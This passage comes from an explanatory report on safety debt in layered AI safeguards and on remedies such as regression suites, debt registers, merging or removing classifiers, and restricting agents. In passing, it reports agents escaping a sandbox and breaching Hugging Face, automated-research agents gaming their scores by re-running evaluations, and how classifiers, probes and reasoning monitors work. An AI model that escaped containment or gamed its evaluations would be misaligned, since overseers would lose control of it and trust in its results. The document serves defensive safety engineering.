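A trained refusal has no such line, and engineers who return to an older model lose everything else the newer one learned. Testing is also harder because a model's answers vary. A unit test, which checks one small piece of code, normally gives the same result each time, so a single failure proves that something is wrong. If a patch to a model leaves a 2% chance of a harmful answer, a tester who tries the prompt once will miss the problem 98% of the time. Even 50 tries would miss it about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

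Incomplete fixes might be less common with trained patches than with code patches, but regressive fixes are probably more common. A code patch usually fixes only what its author wrote it to fix, so variants get through, whereas a retrained classifier can generalise to unfamiliar variants, as Peng and colleagues' did. However, further training can alter every weight in a model, and so can change behaviour that nobody meant to touch. Li and Paxson found that security patches tend to change less code than other bug fixes, and they cite research on two software projects in which larger changes were more likely to need a later fix.

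AI companies can also hide their repairs more easily than projects with public code can. For more than half of the vulnerabilities in Li and Paxson's study, the repair was visible in public code over a week before the announcement, so attackers could learn about a flaw by reading the fix. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers doesn't reveal its repairs this way, although attackers can still probe the classifier. A developer loses this advantage when it releases its models for anyone to download.

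These failure rates shouldn't be applied to AI safety systems, but they help show what accumulation could mean. Suppose that 5% of safety patches introduce a new error and that the errors are independent. A stack with fifty patches would then have a 92% chance of having had at least one such error (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), even if the fiftieth patch is no riskier than the first. A long series of patches can therefore cause regular trouble at a constant rate, and a team might easily mistake that trouble for growing debt.

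To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether later fixes fail more often than earlier ones, which none of these studies reports. They could adapt Li and Paxson's method by counting, for each fix, how many earlier fixes had changed the same code, then comparing the failure rate of, say, sixth fixes with that of fifty-first fixes. They would have to account for the code's original difficulty, since code that has needed fifty fixes was probably difficult from the start. Public histories of open-source projects already contain the necessary data, but for a commercial safety stack, only the company could do the count.

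## Ways to reduce the debt, and how well each is supported

A company can start reducing its debt before anyone has done that count. Replay and Conflict-Aware Freezing limit the damage from a single round of training. Five other remedies apply to the whole safety stack: recording its gaps, retesting old failures, merging layers, removing layers, and restricting what the AI system can do. Merging has the best evidence, because Anthropic published measurements from before and after a redesign.

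### Recording gaps in a debt register

Wallich and Douglas recommend a debt register, whose entries they call debt cards. Their example is a chatbot that becomes an agent. The cleaning shop's assistant could go through the same change. While it only answered questions, the shop had to check only text. Once it can place orders, a customer may get it to ship two products that are dangerous together, without a harmful word in the conversation. An entry for that gap could contain the following invented details:

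| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gap | The classifiers judge text, and nothing checks the orders |
| Origin | The ordering feature, released in March |
| Temporary patch | A blocklist of 40 products |
| Known dependants | The fraud team's alerts, which read the blocklist's log |
| Proper repair | A check on every order, about 15 working days |
| Review | When the order check goes live, or on 1 September at the latest |

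Wallich and Douglas also give a test for deciding whether harm is containable. It is containable only if

time until harm > time to detect the problem + time to respond.

Suppose the shop needs one hour to notice a dangerous order and two hours to cancel it. Staff can stop the parcel if the warehouse ships orders after four hours, but not if the shop introduces one-hour delivery, even though nobody has changed a safeguard. With a written recipe, the customer has the information as soon as the reply appears, so the shop has to block the reply before then.

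In a replay of the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In a September incident, detection and response together took about two and three-quarter hours. That would have been fast enough in July, but too slow for an agent that could do its damage in an hour.

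The register is a proposal, and Wallich and Douglas report no trial of it. At half an hour per entry, recording fifty patches would take only about three working days, compared with the six days the shop lost because nobody had written down what its old rules were for. But recording a shortcut doesn't repair it. In the language-model projects that Selvanayagam and colleagues studied, developers removed only about half of the shortcuts they had labelled in their code.

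Engineers also can't record what they don't know about, such as the second fault that Anthropic's workaround was hiding. A register is still useful for known dependencies, such as the health service's threshold of 0.7, but engineers need tests to find unknown ones.

### Rerunning old failures after every change

A regression suite could work like this:

1. After each incident, the team adds the reported prompt, several rewordings, and some harmless requests that resemble it.
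2. After a change to any layer, the team runs the suite on the whole stack and on each layer alone. Otherwise an early layer that blocks a prompt can hide a failure in a later one.
3. The team repeats each prompt enough times to tell a real change from chance, and compares the results with those for the previous version.
4. If a protection has weakened, the team repairs it before release or enters it in the register.

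A team can run the suite automatically. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, recommends running predefined attacks whenever somebody updates the model, changes a prompt or reconfigures an agent. OpenAI promised sycophancy tests after the GPT-4o update, and both OpenAI and Anthropic turned failures from 2026 into new tests. These examples show that the method is practical, but not how many regressions it prevents.

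Rerunning old jailbreaks can take a lot of compute. If a patched model still gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, a tester needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. A suite of 500 old jailbreaks would need 75,000 runs after every change, and the suite grows with each incident. A team could run a random sample of the suite after small changes and the full suite only before major releases, but it might find some regressions late.

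A test suite can also mislead the people who rely on it. If engineers adjust a patch until every test passes, the patch may handle those prompts and little else. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design safety training for small models and score each attempt on standard tests. One group worked on a single test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model processes. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection tests, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap; the negative figure means the model became worse.

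Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three larger groups, each working on a different jailbreak test. The typical agent's best method closed 24% to 79% of the gap on its own group's test. Each group's winning method made almost no difference, on average, on three measures that the group had not worked on.

The same experiment shows why a suite needs harmless requests as well as jailbreaks. On two of the three jailbreak tests, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for causing too many refusals scored much better on safety than the methods they accepted. The rejected methods closed 80% of the gap on one test, compared with 29% for the accepted methods, and 95% compared with 43% on the other. A team that tested only jailbreaks would have chosen the rejected methods, even though in the worst case a model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58%.

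More varied tests reduce the overfitting. When the agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, their top method also beat the original model on a test no agent had seen, for all ten failures studied. A developer can do something similar by hiding part of the suite from the engineers who write the patches, and replacing that part once they have seen it.

The developer should also set the number of runs in advance. Chen and colleagues caught 39 attempts at cheating among the agents' 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent re-ran the same model hoping to get a better score by chance. An engineer with a deadline and an unreliable test could easily do the same.

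### Merging layers

Anthropic's replacement of its separate input and output classifiers shows what consolidation can achieve, but the usual comparison overstates the gain. It sets the 0.38% refusal rate on real traffic from the original 2025 study against the 2026 system's 0.05%, which comes from a different study. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports results for Anthropic's later version of the old design, which is a fairer baseline.

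| Design | Relative computing cost | Real queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe first, probe and classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

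A probe is a simple formula that scores the protected model's internal activity. It needs almost no extra compute because the model has already calculated that activity. With the probe, the final system uses 96.5% less compute than the old design and refuses about a third fewer queries. Part of the saving came from updating the larger classifier and making it run more efficiently, which cut compute to a third even without checking exchanges in two stages.

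The security gain is less certain. At the old rate of discovery, 198,000 test queries would have revealed 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the testers' questions and rewards between rounds.

The total engineering time for the redesign is unknown, but testing the final version alone took an estimated 1,736 hours, or about ten months of full-time work for one person. A small company might reasonably decide that its old filters weren't troublesome enough to justify that much work.

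Engineers often resist rewrites because an untidy old system may contain fixes that nobody remembers. A merged system can also have a single blind spot where two separate layers had different ones. Anthropic reduced the risk of losing forgotten fixes with a shadow deployment, in which the new system scored a month of real traffic before the company relied on its decisions. The probe helps with the risk of a single blind spot, because a probe and a classifier share fewer errors than two classifiers do.

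The redesigned system still has dependencies, though Anthropic has documented them. For suspicious exchanges, the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's, so retraining either one could make the blocking threshold wrong. The probe also depends on the internal activity of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a new model would presumably need a new probe.

### Removing safeguards

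Removing patches is the only remedy that directly reduces the number of layers. A team can give each temporary patch an expiry date that triggers a review, in which someone has to justify keeping it. The patch should not switch off automatically on that date, because that could open a gap without anyone noticing.

For the review, the team switches the layer off in a test copy of the stack and runs the regression suite. If nothing gets worse, the team can let the layer keep scoring live traffic without blocking anything, and check what it would have blocked. The team deletes the layer only after these checks, and keeps a copy it can restore quickly.

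There is little published evidence on removal. In the closest thing to a test (second row of the table above), Anthropic removed the separate output classifier and asked people to attack the remaining system. The attackers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often as before. But Anthropic had also given the remaining classifier access to the whole exchange, so this was as much a replacement as a removal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that the old output classifier could have stayed as an extra layer, but nobody reported how much protection it would have added.

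A safeguard that has never blocked anything may still protect against something rare. Suppose a filter for nerve-agent requests has blocked nothing in a million messages. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of such requests could still be as high as three per million, or up to 300 a year for a service with 100 million messages a year. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents the company's safeguards as defence in depth, an approach that accepts some overlap because any single layer may fail.

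Live traffic is a poor test of a filter for rare threats, such as a nerve-agent filter, because the filter may seldom fire even if it is needed. A team can test it with simulated attacks instead. If the filter stops attacks that every other layer misses, the team should keep it. If the other layers stop all of them, removing the filter becomes more reasonable, although the simulated attacks may omit methods their writers didn't think of.

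Testing layers one at a time can mislead a team when the layers overlap. If two filters block the same ten jailbreaks, switching off either one does no visible harm, so both look unnecessary, but deleting both would let all ten jailbreaks through. The team therefore has to repeat the tests after every removal, which makes clearing out a large stack slow.

Some patches aren't worth this effort, like the ugly code Fowler describes that nobody needs to change. The best candidates for removal are layers that cause many false refusals or complicate every release.

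### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer can avoid the need for some filters by giving an agent fewer powers. Suppose the shop's assistant reads text from five untrusted sources, such as customer emails and product reviews, and can take eight kinds of action. A planted instruction then has 40 possible routes from a source to an action. If the assistant can no longer send emails, change prices or issue refunds, 25 routes remain, and the shop needs no filter for the other 15.

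OpenAI took this approach after the Hugging Face incident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped the most advanced models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then allowed code to run in a more limited way and assessed each workload before letting it resume. It also reduced standing privileges (permissions that stay in force between tasks) and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

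OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research, and many workloads were still on hold in mid-August. Its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Restrictions may take longer to build than a monitor, but monitoring uses extra computing every time the agent works.

These figures don't show how much less useful the restricted agent is, which is the drawback that matters most to a customer. Measuring it would require giving the same tasks to the agent with and without the restrictions, then counting the tasks it completes and the attacks that succeed. If the shop's assistant can't issue refunds, for example, a person has to issue them, and the shop may prefer the filters. The case for restricting agents depends on this comparison, and OpenAI's costs are not a substitute for it.

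Restrictions can also fail, as OpenAI's did in September because DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, was misconfigured. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI now recommends using partly trained versions of its own advanced models to attack sandboxes. Testers would also attack any service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. This makes sense because an agent looking for a way out may try routes the designers never considered. For the same reason, restrictions need retesting whenever a more capable model arrives, so they reduce maintenance work but don't eliminate it.

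### Whether automation changes the balance

AI agents could do much of this work more cheaply than people. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) reported that an automated agent had reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. In August, Chen and colleagues followed with a much larger study, carried out in Anthropic's fellowship programme, which covered ten alignment failures, including deception, privacy violations and invented facts.

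Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents improved the targeted behaviour in all ten cases. They also beat the best human proposal on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, though the 28 researchers couldn't test and revise theirs. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150.

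The check for side effects was weaker than the check for success. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school maths and following precise instructions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's margin of error lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a model could lose roughly 11 points and still pass.

Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within its margin of error, but together they look less like chance. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 tries. The true probability is higher because the ten cases share only five original models. Even so, Anthropic's claim that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is too confident.

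This check also couldn't detect cross-risk interactions of the kind that Meng and colleagues found, such as a fix for deception that makes a model easier to jailbreak. In a further experiment that did look for them, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce all ten failures together. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the failures, increased refusals of harmless requests or made the model more aware that it was being tested. After about 60 hours, the best attempt, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model.

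Fixing ten failures in one step is closer to consolidation than to patching, and may be the most promising use of automation for reducing the debt. But neither experiment applied fixes one after another, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training. The study shows that agents can reduce the work needed to make a fix, but it provides little evidence about the extra maintenance that accumulated fixes create.

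One result suggests that automated patches could increase maintenance work. For every failure, the agents' methods became more complex over time. More complex methods scored higher overall, but mostly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage, the advantage shrank or reversed. On deception, a middle-ranked method did about as well in simulated conversations as the top-ranked one. Developers might therefore be able to limit complexity without losing much performance.

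Making patches faster to write also encourages a developer to make more of them. In the earlier example, each update took one day plus a twentieth of a day for every update before it, so 100 updates took about 348 days. If agents cut the one day to a tenth of a day and the developer makes 1,000 updates, the total rises to about 25,000 days, assuming each earlier update still adds a twentieth of a day. To keep the total near 350 days, the time each earlier update adds would have to fall a hundredfold. Agents could make the problem worse if they only write patches, but might reduce this added time if they also test for interactions, merge rules and delete old ones.

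### What a safety case would require when a safeguard changes

As patches arrive faster, developers need a rule for when a change requires reviewing the whole stack, and a safety case could provide one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, long used in safety-critical industries, as structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument relies on a safeguard, developers should reassess the argument when they change that safeguard.

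OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

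Several of the proposals would make dependencies easier to manage. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or scoring other models. That would expose some undeclared consumers. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, which would protect the monitors that read this reasoning from changes in training.

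The requirements for changing a safeguard have to be inferred. If a developer must have valid documents to continue a run, then loosening a network restriction halfway through should require revising the argument and seeking approval again. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, so changing a filter on a released product would not require these steps.

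OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to released models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary source, the company reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. Those conditions would cover the shop's assistant when it gains the ability to place orders, but they don't obviously cover a retrained classifier or a deleted rule.

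Reviewing every small change would delay urgent patches, and a developer might put off useful repairs to avoid the paperwork. A sensible rule would let engineers block an active attack at once and update the argument within a few days. A written argument can also be wrong, as OpenAI's was in September when it assumed that an agent couldn't reach the internet. But writing an assumption down gives engineers something specific to test. In the health service, the safety case would state that the threshold of 0.7 is correct only while the classifier scores medical questions 0.2 too high, and the team that retrained the classifier would have to address that statement before release.
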